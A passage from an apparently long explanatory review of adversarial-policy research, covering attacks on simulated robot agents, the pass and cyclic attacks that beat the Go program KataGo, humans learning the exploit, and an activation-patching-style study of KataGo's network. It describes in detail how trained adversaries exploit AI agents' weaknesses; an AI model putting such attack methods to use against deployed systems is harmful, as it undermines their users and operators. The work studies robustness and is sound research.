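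Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the opponent influences the victim's action, which is closer to the cause of a loss. They trained a network to copy the victim's behaviour, then estimated this influence at every timestep from the network's gradients, which show how much a small change in each input changes the output. Their adversary earned extra reward for changing the victim's next action a lot while changing its observation only a little, and the reward counted for more when the estimated influence was high. It won about 60% of games in *You Shall Not Pass*, compared with about 50% for the original attack. When they replaced the influence estimates with random ones, it won about 40%. These are averages over runs that varied a good deal, but they suggest that an attacker gains more from knowing what the victim responds to than from making the victim's observations as strange as possible.

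### Victims with memory

The runner's network has no memory, so the 128 recorded numbers cover all its hidden layers. The victims in the other three games are LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry information from one timestep to the next. Gleave and colleagues recorded only the feed-forward layers of these networks, not the memory. The victim can have the same 128 numbers at two moments but different memory, and may then act differently. If an adversary works by gradually shifting the victim's memory, these recordings could miss much of the effect.

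Memory may give a victim little protection against an adversarial opponent, because the opponent is present at every timestep. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, report that recurrent policies are less sensitive to a disturbance in a single observation, because they base each action on a sequence of observations. But the adversarial goalie still won 93% of its games against a kicker with memory.

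### Blinding the victim

To test whether the adversary wins through what the runner observes, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game, and left the other inputs alone. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, up from 47% before the change.

The runner was therefore able to reach the finish line, but information about the adversary's position was stopping it. The adversary can't have been winning mainly by getting in the way, because a runner that cannot see an obstacle is more likely to hit it. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse on average with more information, since it could ignore anything useless. The runner, however, had learned to rely on the opponent's position, which helps against an opponent that physically blocks it but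 can make it lose to this adversary.

Guo and colleagues repeated the test in five games, including the strategy video game *StarCraft II*. Gong and colleagues repeated it with an attack that rewards the adversary for reaching unfamiliar situations. The table shows how often the victim avoided losing, first when it could see the opponent and then when it could not. The first two columns of results come from Guo and colleagues' experiments.

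| Game | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | Gong and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48% → 97% | 26% → 98% | 18% → 40% |
| Kick and Defend | 45% → 97% | 14% → 94% | 16% → 90% |
| Sumo Humans | 65% → 68% | 53% → 67% | 58% → 70% |
| Sumo Ants | 91% → 95% | 86% → 87% | 89% → 91% |
| StarCraft II | 64% → 98% | 2% → 24% | 3% → 14% |

The original finding holds up well in *You Shall Not Pass* and *Kick and Defend*, except that Gong and colleagues' blocker still beat the blinded runner in 60% of games, so it probably also obstructs the runner physically. Blinding makes much less difference in the sumo games, and in *StarCraft II* the two stronger attacks win most games even against a blinded victim. The claim that adversaries win by manipulating what the victim observes is therefore well supported for some attacks in some games, but it is not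 a general rule.

Bui and colleagues ran the opposite test by blinding the adversary. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a normal blocker that could not see the runner won 1% of games, down from 38%. The win rate of Gleave and colleagues' type of adversary fell only from 56% to 48%. This adversary needs very little information about the runner's actions, so collapsing in nearly the same way must work in game after game. In *Sumo Humans*, however, blinding the same attack cut its wins from 22% of games to none, although it tied 83%.

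Blinding shows that the adversary's position causes the runner's losses, but not which activations are responsible. Patching activations from a blinded run into a sighted one, a few units at a time, could show which ones keep the runner from falling. None of these robot studies reports trying this. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in systems where several deep reinforcement learning agents interact. They recommend activation patching, among other methods, and warn that explanations drawn from a network after training often have little predictive power.

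The blinded runner also completes a cycle, in which it beats the adversary, the adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the blinded runner. One link is weak, because the sighted runner beats the normal blocker in only about 53% of games. In a later talk, Gleave and colleagues offered this non-transitivity as a reason why self-play left the victims vulnerable. But they acknowledged that they had tested only victims trained by self-play. Without victims trained another way for comparison, their experiments can't establish that self-play caused the vulnerability.

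### Smaller bodies

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to exploit when the adversary controls more of its input. Image classifiers, similarly, seem easier to fool when they have more inputs. The researchers could test this idea on the two sumo games, because the opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers of the victim's input in *Sumo Humans* and 15 in *Sumo Ants*. As they expected, the adversaries won far less often in *Sumo Ants*.

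However, the games differ in more than the number of inputs. An ant has four legs and is probably harder to topple than a humanoid. It also has 8 joints to control instead of 17, and its network was trained separately. A cleaner experiment would keep the same bodies and hide only some of the opponent's joints from the victim. Blinding the runner, which hides all of them, left it almost immune to the original attack, but this doesn't show whether vulnerability rises steadily with the number of visible joints.

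In *Sumo Ants*, the game ends in a tie if an ant falls from the arena without touching its opponent. Guo and colleagues' adversary learned to do this and avoided losing in about 88% of games, although it hardly ever won. Blinding the victim made no real difference, which makes sense if the adversary is using the rule and not the victim's reaction. A low win rate in this game may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to tie.

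Gong and colleagues also tested ants in *Run to Goal*, where the first robot to cross its finish line wins and jumping out of the arena doesn't help. Guo and colleagues' attack won only 3% of games, while Gong and colleagues' won 27%. A regular opponent won about 42%, so even the better attack was less effective than ordinary play. Still, the improvement against the same victim shows that the earlier attack failed at least partly because of the attacker, and that a small body is not a reliable defence by itself.

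## How trained adversaries and people beat superhuman Go programs

None of the simulated robots was an expert, and a much stronger agent might have fewer weaknesses. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be an unusually hard target. It plays far above human level and checks its network's suggestions by searching ahead. Their adversaries still beat it in nearly every game, and a strong amateur then learned to beat it without computer help.

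### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, a procedure they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because also learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also searches before it moves. An ordinary search uses one network to choose moves for both sides. This suits self-play, but here it would predict KataGo's replies using the adversary's own network. Wang and colleagues instead use adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, which applies KataGo's usual selection rule on the adversary's turns. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a move from the resulting probabilities.

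Suppose a trap wins the game for the adversary if KataGo ignores it and loses the game if KataGo defends, and KataGo's network gives a total probability of 0.95 to moves that ignore it. A search that assumes the best reply would value the trap at −1, a certain loss. The adversarial search values it at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so the adversary sets the trap.

This method predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, and less well when it searches. A more exact variant runs KataGo's full search at every simulated turn. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that would take about 2.5 million visits per move, so Wang and colleagues trained with the simpler method.

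The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, while KataGo's has 40 blocks and 256 channels. It started from random weights, which favored finding KataGo's weaknesses over learning ordinary strong Go. But a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, and Timbers and colleagues blamed a lack of wins for the failure of their chess adversary.

Wang and colleagues overcame this partly by keeping KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point of the board, so that the adversary could learn from games it lost. They also used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, they raised that network's search in stages to 131,072 visits. The curriculum was possible because KataGo's developers publish networks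 from throughout its training. An attacker who had only the finished program would probably find it much harder to get started.

### The pass attack and its fix

The first adversary was trained against KataGo without search and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. It secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and placed a few stones in KataGo's area that human players would consider dead. Then both sides passed. Under the scoring rules, these stones stayed on the board, and the empty points around them counted for neither side because they bordered both colours. KataGo scored little beyond its own stones, while the adversary scored its whole corner. Timbers and colleagues' adversary had exploited a similar mistake in an AlphaZero agent.

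KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a less technical account of the same research, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since KataGo would have won under human scoring. However, KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and it lost under the rules that were most common in its training. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier against people.

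A better reason to discount the pass attack is that a little search stops it. The adversary won nearly 100% of games against KataGo without search, but 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits and 8% at 16, and by 32 visits it could no longer win.

Wang and colleagues also patched KataGo so that it cannot pass until its only legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against it. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games between the two without search.

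The patch created a new weakness, though. In a seki, a standoff where whichever side moves first loses its stones, a player should pass, but the patched program can't. Another adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program consistently but lost to the original. Because a win against only the patched version could come from the patch itself, any new attack had to be tested on both versions.

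### A cyclic attack, move by move

Repeating the training against the patched program produced an adversary that wins differently. It leads KataGo into building a cyclic group, then surrounds and captures it. Wang and colleagues' Go expert analysed one typical game, in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

- **Moves 1–9.** The adversary's opening moves are poor. KataGo already has a clear advantage, and its own estimate of its winning chances passes 90%.
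- **Move 20.** The adversary begins a tactic that leaves it with a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly plays close to the edge, so the centre falls to KataGo. This may help the attack later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.
- **Move 74.** The adversary starts to use its "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, it slowly surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which have looped around and joined up with themselves.
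- **Up to move 189.** KataGo can still save the loop with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
- **Move 189.** The adversary closes the trap, and the loop can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no chance of recovering.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it tends to win or lose by a wide margin. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5.

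The adversary found a different successful attack before it came to rely on loops. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups with few liberties left, mostly ones that did not form loops. It surrounded these groups with single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep its groups connected. This attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Loops became the main method at around 270 million steps, and the adversary began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near 500 million. KataGo may therefore have a wider weakness with large groups, and loops may be the way to exploit it that works best against search.

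The adversary can also play on smaller boards, but it wins only on boards of at least 12×12, the same sizes on which it builds loops.

### Search as a defence

The cyclic attack works against both the original program and the patched one. The table shows the adversary's results against the original, with the adversary always using 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
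|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Against the patched program at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Achieving it is slow, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

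Search can correct a network's mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, so a more distant capture is harder to find. If a search has to consider three plausible moves at every turn, finding a trap two moves deeper takes nine times as much computation. The adversary seems to have learned to exploit this. In 25 wins by an earlier version against weaker search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins by the final version against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

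Depth alone can't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which the capture was only three moves away, and KataGo had chosen a losing move in all six with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits it found a correct move in five. In the other, it still failed at 1 million visits and succeeded only at 2.5 million.

One possible reason is that the network gives the saving move a very low probability. Under KataGo's selection rule, if that probability is 0.0001 and the leading move looks better by 0.1, the search doesn't try the saving move until 1.1 × 0.0001 × √N exceeds 0.1, at about N = 830,000 playouts.

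More search might also lower the adversary's win rate without making KataGo better at judging loops. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo searches more, and KataGo might build fewer loops. To avoid these complications, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could still have won, and had it search them with more visits. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. So more search helps KataGo play these positions even after the loop has formed.

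More search didn't help in the hardest cases. Wang and colleagues took five positions that KataGo could still have won, from games it had lost with 1 million visits, and gave it 1 billion visits for a single move. It chose a losing move in all five. This shows that a thousandfold increase in search can fail to correct the mistake, but not how often it would fail, because all five positions came from games KataGo had already lost.

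The win rates in the table may understate the weakness. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games against 1 million visits, but in five of those it let the loop escape after reaching a winning position. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search more accurately, it found the right move in all five. Winning those games would have raised its win rate to 92%.

### The cost of the attack

Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, an older data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 days, so the attack used about 14% as much compute. Most of that compute was used to run KataGo's search during the later stages of the curriculum, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the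 patched program at 4,096 visits. Training the pass adversary took only 0.13% of KataGo's compute.

These figures matter because anyone could eventually beat KataGo by training a better Go program. To show that it has found a specific weakness, an adversary should need much less training compute than its victim and should also be poor at Go in general.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

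Wang and colleagues let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for beginners down to 1, just below the stronger dan ranks, so 17 kyu is a novice's level.

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, also played both adversaries. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

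The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and even novices beat the adversary. Ratings can't describe this non-transitive cycle. Wang and colleagues put the top human at 3,845 Elo points and KataGo with 512 visits at about 4,500. With a gap of 655 points, the human's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(655/400)), or about 2%. A 17-kyu player should score practically zero, yet the adversary wins more than 97% of games against a KataGo that searches eight times as much.

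The adversary predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have weakened its play against them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of these opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo.

Gleave and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which use convolutional networks similar to KataGo's. The adversary had never trained against either program, and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the researchers estimate that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games.

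### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot and the strongest available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network in that test was newer than the one the adversary had trained against. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games. Leela Zero clearly has the weakness, so the trained adversary's low win rate against it probably reflects the adversary's inability to adapt to a new opponent.

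To beat the program, Pelrine first builds a small group inside the program's area, so that the program surrounds it and forms a loop. He then surrounds the loop from outside. Finally, he secures the capture before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* adds that he distracted the program with moves elsewhere.

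In Pelrine's game against KataGo, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own loop. He had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

He also gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. A professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, he had completed his ring around the loop, but the ring was weak in many places, and the bot could easily have saved its group or captured key stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

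Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's Fine Art. Because people can adapt it to different programs and positions, it must be a general strategy rather than one exact sequence of moves, which would stop working as soon as the program replied differently.

### Beating KataGo by playing well

When Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026, he tried to keep as much of his two-stone lead as he could, rather than lure the program into a loop.

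The match conditions also helped Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to 羅's *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo was not allowed to compute during Shin's turns.

Shin planned to avoid fighting. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but Son reports that he said it made a month of preparation useless. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

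In the second game, he steered into a long standard opening sequence. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, this settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less room for complications. He still fought, however, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* credits his 4.5-point win to move 102, which cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. In the third game, he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

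Shin told The Korea Times that one of KataGo's weaknesses is that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. That may have made his lead easier to protect, but he had no method that reliably made KataGo collapse. He said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap. Before the match, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with that handicap.

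### Beating Go programs by playing badly

A month later, Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, described the opposite approach in a livestream. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on 凤凰网, he said people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool. He called this a bug in the programs and said such wins don't come from real strength. He added that researchers had first used weak programs to beat strong ones, and that people could now win this way even after giving the program nine stones.

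This closely matches Wang and colleagues' experiments and Pelrine's games, so it is better read as a description of a known attack than as new evidence. The post includes no game records. Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the bug then. He may be right, since AlphaGo was an earlier program of a similar kind, but the post includes no test of the claim.

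Wang and colleagues' tests contradict the post's claim that more chaotic play works better against the program, which Ke said doesn't know what its opponent is doing. The researchers wrote four simple attacks, which played random legal moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral, or a mirror image of KataGo's last move. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo without search, but none worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits. Against the patched program, all four failed almost completely even without search.

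In 2016, Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo with a move that commentators called divine. According to 경향신문's *신공지능*, he said in April 2026 that the move was really a trick, which he played because he could hardly win by normal means. Unlike the cyclic attack, it decided a single game and gave other players no method to repeat.

### Strength and robustness

These results make sense once we measure strength and robustness separately. A program's strength is its average result against some set of opponents, while its robustness is its result against its best response, the strategy that does best against it. A more exploitable program is therefore less robust.

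If a program always beats 999 opponents and always loses to one more, its average win rate is 99.9% and its worst is 0%. Better play against the 999 can't raise the average, and it may leave the worst case at 0%.

Shin, the best human player, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by good play, while Pelrine beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine. The two results aren't directly comparable because they involve different versions of the program. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some loop positions, which stopped the original adversary but not later ones. Still, Shin's need for a handicap is weak evidence of how KataGo would do against an opponent who knows a specific weakness.

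A weaker program can be less vulnerable to a particular attack. As the adversary got better at beating strong KataGo networks, its win rate against one very early network fell. Wang and colleagues' expert suggests that the early network, like a beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and that some of these happened to save its large groups. In ordinary games, the same habit would lose points.

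### What game records leave open

A game record contains the moves and the result, but different faults in a network can produce the same moves. When KataGo fails to save a group that forms a loop, its network may have rated the group as safe, so the search would not favor the saving move even after examining it. Or the network may have given that move such a low probability that the search hardly examined it. Both faults could be present.

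Successful defences are just as hard to interpret. The expert reviewed ten games that the adversary lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the trap. It may have detected the danger, but most of its moves were also normal for a program finishing off an easy win.

The games also can't show whether the loop itself causes KataGo's mistake, because each one combines a loop with a very large group, scattered enemy stones and an opponent that has played strangely from the start. KataGo's win predictions usually stay above 99% until shortly before the capture. This confirms that it misjudges these positions, but doesn't show which feature misleads it. To find out, a researcher has to change the loop while keeping almost everything else on the board the same, and then see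 what changes inside the network.

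## KataGo's activations on nearly identical board positions

When KataGo loses to the cyclic adversary, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues tracked this error through whole games, then looked for its source inside the network by comparing KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contains a loop.

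### A confident forecast that fails late

They measured the error with cross-entropy loss, which Wu also uses to train KataGo's forecast of the winner. If KataGo gives itself a probability p of winning and then loses the game, its loss at that move is

loss = −ln(1 − p)

A wrong forecast has a log loss of 0.69 if made with 50% confidence, 4.6 with 99% and 6.9 with 99.9%, so confident mistakes raise the average much more. In games that the adversary won against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the average log loss stayed well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo's forecast could still have reversed just before the capture, because play often continues long after KataGo has lost the loop.

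Until its last chance to save the loop, KataGo has a winning position, so a forecast of 99% would be reasonable if it went on to play correctly. KataGo also learned to forecast from self-play, where a deliberate attack on a loop is unlikely. Part of the error in its forecasts is therefore not a misjudgement of the board. The clearest evidence of misjudgement comes after the last chance has gone. KataGo then loses against correct play whatever it does, but it often still forecasts an almost certain win until the capture is one move away.

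Some reversals are messier. In one randomly selected game, KataGo's forecast swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. A ko is a position where both sides could recapture the same point forever, so the rules make each player move elsewhere before retaking it. The adversary's forecast changed much more slowly over the game and was less confident. The adversary had learned from games against KataGo, so its forecast could take KataGo's mistakes into account.

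All these forecasts come from KataGo with search. For the activation study, Wang and colleagues ran the network on each position without search, which shows what the network contributes to the error before search can correct it.

### Four pairs of positions

The adversary's games have unusual features besides the loop, and these could also change KataGo's activations. The simplest study, comparing activations in these games with activations in ordinary games as Gleave and colleagues did for the robots, therefore couldn't show whether the loop matters.

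Wang and colleagues instead used matched pairs, in which two positions differ so little that a difference in their activations can be traced to one feature. Comparing each position with its partner also removes the need for a statistical model of normal activations. They made three pairs in which a small change completes or breaks a loop, and a fourth as a control.

| Pair | Origin | Change | State of KataGo's group |
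|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Built by hand, with few moves available | Swap the colours of two neighbouring stones | Dead |
| Human game | A game between one of the researchers and KataGo | Change the colour of one stone | Dead |
| Adversary game | Adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | Move one stone by one point | Alive, with KataGo winning |
| Control | Derived from the adversary game | Move the latest stone | Loop already broken in both versions |

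In the first three pairs, the change doesn't affect the best moves, any group's liberties, or whether any group lives or dies. The score also stays the same, except in the human game, where it changes by at most one point and the same player still wins. A player who understood the position would therefore evaluate both boards similarly, but many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently in the constructed pair and the human game.

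The large group, the surrounding stones and the true result are the same in both versions, so closing the loop must be what changes KataGo's judgement. Game records could not show this. In the discussion *Go has been un-solved*, a commenter made a similar comparison and found that KataGo-style networks misjudged a surrounding group that linked back to itself but correctly judged similar groups that didn't link back.

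The change is also tiny in the network's input. In the format that Wu described in 2019, each board point has 18 yes-or-no values, or 6,498 for the whole board. If nothing else changes, switching the colour of one stone alters only two of them, the value that marks a stone of the player to move and the value that marks an opposing stone. The liberties need to stay fixed because the input also marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. An edit that took a 40-stone group from three liberties to two would alter 80 more values.

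The input also includes the locations of the last five moves. In the real game behind the third pair, KataGo had just played the stone that closed the loop. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a different connecting move nearby so that they could shift the loop's stone without shifting the latest move. In the control pair, they did shift the latest move, which changes the move history as well as the stones. A channel that does not respond to this change is probably not reacting to small edits in general.

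### Nine versions of the network

Wang and colleagues also compared nine checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. The middle one is the reference, which was the strongest KataGo network at the time of their main experiments and the main target of their attack. The last two were adversarially trained, meaning that some of their training games started from positions taken from the attack, and they handle some loop positions better.

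| Checkpoint | Training steps (billions) | Distance from the reference (millions of steps) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 | 10.82 | 1,017 before | No |
| 468 | 11.08 | 763 before | No |
| 478 | 11.29 | 551 before | No |
| 492 | 11.57 | 266 before | No |
| 505 (reference) | 11.84 | 0 | No |
| 522 | 12.10 | 256 after | No |
| 535 | 12.35 | 510 after | No |
| 559 | 12.60 | 764 after | Yes |
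| 580 | 12.86 | 1,020 after | Yes |

The spacing of the checkpoints helps separate the effects of adversarial training from those of training in general. A network's activations drift during training, even without training on loops. But checkpoints 455 and 580 are almost the same number of training steps from the reference, as are 468 and 559. If the retrained checkpoint's activations in each pair differ more from the reference's, the number of training steps can't be the reason, though other changes to KataGo's training in the same months could be.

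### Measuring the difference between two networks

The researchers recorded the network's main convolutional layers, from the first layer through 40 blocks to the output of the network's shared trunk. Write A_m(l, c, p) for the activation of checkpoint m in layer l, channel c and board point p, and R for the reference checkpoint. For a given position, their first measure is the largest activation in each layer:

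M_m(l) = max over c and p of |A_m(l, c, p)|

The second is the largest difference from the reference:

D_m(l) = max over c and p of |A_m(l, c, p) − A_R(l, c, p)|

Activations grow larger deeper in the network, so a raw difference can make later layers seem to have changed more than they have. The third measure corrects for this by dividing by the reference's largest activation in the same layer:

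N_m(l) = D_m(l) / M_R(l)

For example, a difference of 1 in an early layer with a maximum of 4 gives 0.25. A difference of 5 in a late layer with a maximum of 40 gives 0.125, so in relative terms the early layer changed twice as much.

The fourth measure averages each channel over the board before comparing. If Ā_m(l, c) is the average of channel c over all 361 points, then

C_m(l) = max over c of |Ā_m(l, c) − Ā_R(l, c)| / max over c of |Ā_R(l, c)|

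The last two measures can point to different channels. Imagine a layer with two channels on a board of only four points:

| Channel | Reference | Retrained | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

The largest difference is 5, at a single point in channel 2, and the largest activation in the reference is 8, so the normalised difference is 5 / 8 ≈ 0.63. The averages for channels 1 and 2 are 1.5 and 2 in the reference, and 4.5 and 0.75 after retraining. The largest change in an average is 3, in channel 1, and dividing this by the reference's largest average gives 3 / 2 = 1.5. Only the measure based on channel averages detects the shift across the whole board.

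In a real layer, the largest difference depends on one number out of 92,416. One extreme value in the reference can also make changes elsewhere in the layer look small. If channel 2 had gone from 50 to 45 instead of from 8 to 3, the normalised difference would have dropped from 0.63 to 0.1, even though every difference in the table would be the same. Averages are less sensitive to single points, but they miss a channel that rises on one side of the board and falls equally on the other. A pattern that appears in both measures is therefore more convincing than one that appears in only one.

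### Retrained checkpoints separate around layer 21

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to the human-game position with its loop intact. Both retrained checkpoints differed from the reference more than any other checkpoint did, including the two equally distant ones from earlier in training.

The normalised difference was small for every checkpoint up to about layer 11. Checkpoint 580 then gradually diverged from the rest, with a pronounced gap around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. With channel averages, all the checkpoints followed a similar pattern until layer 21, where both retrained checkpoints diverged. Checkpoint 580 had received more adversarial training than 559 and was further from the reference, as we would expect if that training caused the difference.

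Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's misjudgement takes place in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. That is possible, but training changes a network wherever a change reduces the loss, which need not be where a mistake begins. For example, an early layer might count some of a loop's liberties twice. Retraining could leave that count unchanged and adjust later layers to correct for it when a group forms a loop. The early layers would then look the same before and after retraining, even though the mistake starts there.

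The curves also cover only one loop position. The retrained networks process it differently, but adversarial training may have changed how they process other positions just as much. Running the same nine checkpoints on the version with the broken loop and on some ordinary positions would show whether the change is specific to loops.

### Two channels in layer 26

To see which channels were changing, the researchers drew each of a layer's 256 channels as a small map of the board, with brighter colours for larger differences. They first compared the reference with checkpoint 580 on the human-game position with its loop. The two networks' activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15. These labels are probably coordinates in the grid of maps.

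They then kept the reference network fixed and changed the position instead. The same channels stood out.

| What changed | Position | M4 and K15 in layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Network, from the reference to checkpoint 580 | Human game, loop intact | Large change across the board |
| Loop broken | Human game | Large change across the board |
| Loop broken | Constructed | Large change, with the opposite sign |
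| Loop opened, but could still close | Adversary game | Visible but fainter change |
| Latest stone moved, loop already broken | Control | No unusual change |

The opposite sign in the constructed pair has a simple explanation, since the researchers found that the sign depends on whose turn it is.

With 256 channels, at least one will stand out in almost any comparison. But there are 32,640 possible pairs, so the same two channels would rarely stand out again by chance. Some channels vary much more than others, which makes a repeat more likely, but a channel that reacts strongly to everything should also have reacted to the control, and these two did not. This is good evidence that M4 and K15 respond to something that changes when a loop opens or closes.

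Some earlier layers also had channels that changed over the whole board. Wang and colleagues gave these less weight because the overall differences in those layers were small.

#### How one stone can change a whole channel

A loop covers only part of the board, yet M4 and K15 also change far away from it. KataGo's convolutions make this possible. Each block has two 3×3 convolutions, and each convolution passes information from a point to its immediate neighbours. The first layer reaches two points in every direction, so after eight more blocks a change at one edge can affect the opposite edge, 18 points away. By layer 26, one stone can influence every point.

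The faster route is global pooling, which Wu built into a few of the blocks. These blocks compute the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board, then use the results to adjust other channels, adding the same amount to every point in a given channel. If the loop changes one of those averages, an entire channel can shift at once.

A shift of this kind is well suited to influencing KataGo's forecast because the part of the network that predicts the winner starts by averaging each channel over the board. Adding 0.5 at all 361 points raises a channel's average by 0.5, whereas adding it at one point raises the average by about 0.001. However, M4 and K15 still pass through many more layers before the forecast, and those layers could amplify or cancel the shift.

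#### Retraining and breaking the loop

Wang and colleagues point out that adversarial training changes these channels in much the same way as breaking the loop does. Suppose, for example, that M4 averages 3 in the reference network when the loop is intact and 1 when it is broken, and that it averages 1.2 in the retrained network, checkpoint 580, when the loop is intact. M4 then responds to the loop in the retrained network roughly as it responds to a position without one in the original network.

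Some of this similarity arises because both differences use the same number, the reference's value of 3. If that number is unusually high, comparing it with any two normal values will give similar differences. The result is therefore good evidence that the reference network responds unusually to the loop, but weaker evidence that retraining fixed that response.

The paper doesn't include a map of the retrained network's activations on the position with the broken loop. An average of 1.1 on that position would mean that retraining had shrunk the gap between the loop and the broken loop from 2 to 0.1, removing most of the response. An average of −0.8 would mean that the gap was still 2 and retraining had only lowered the whole channel.

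#### The fainter pair

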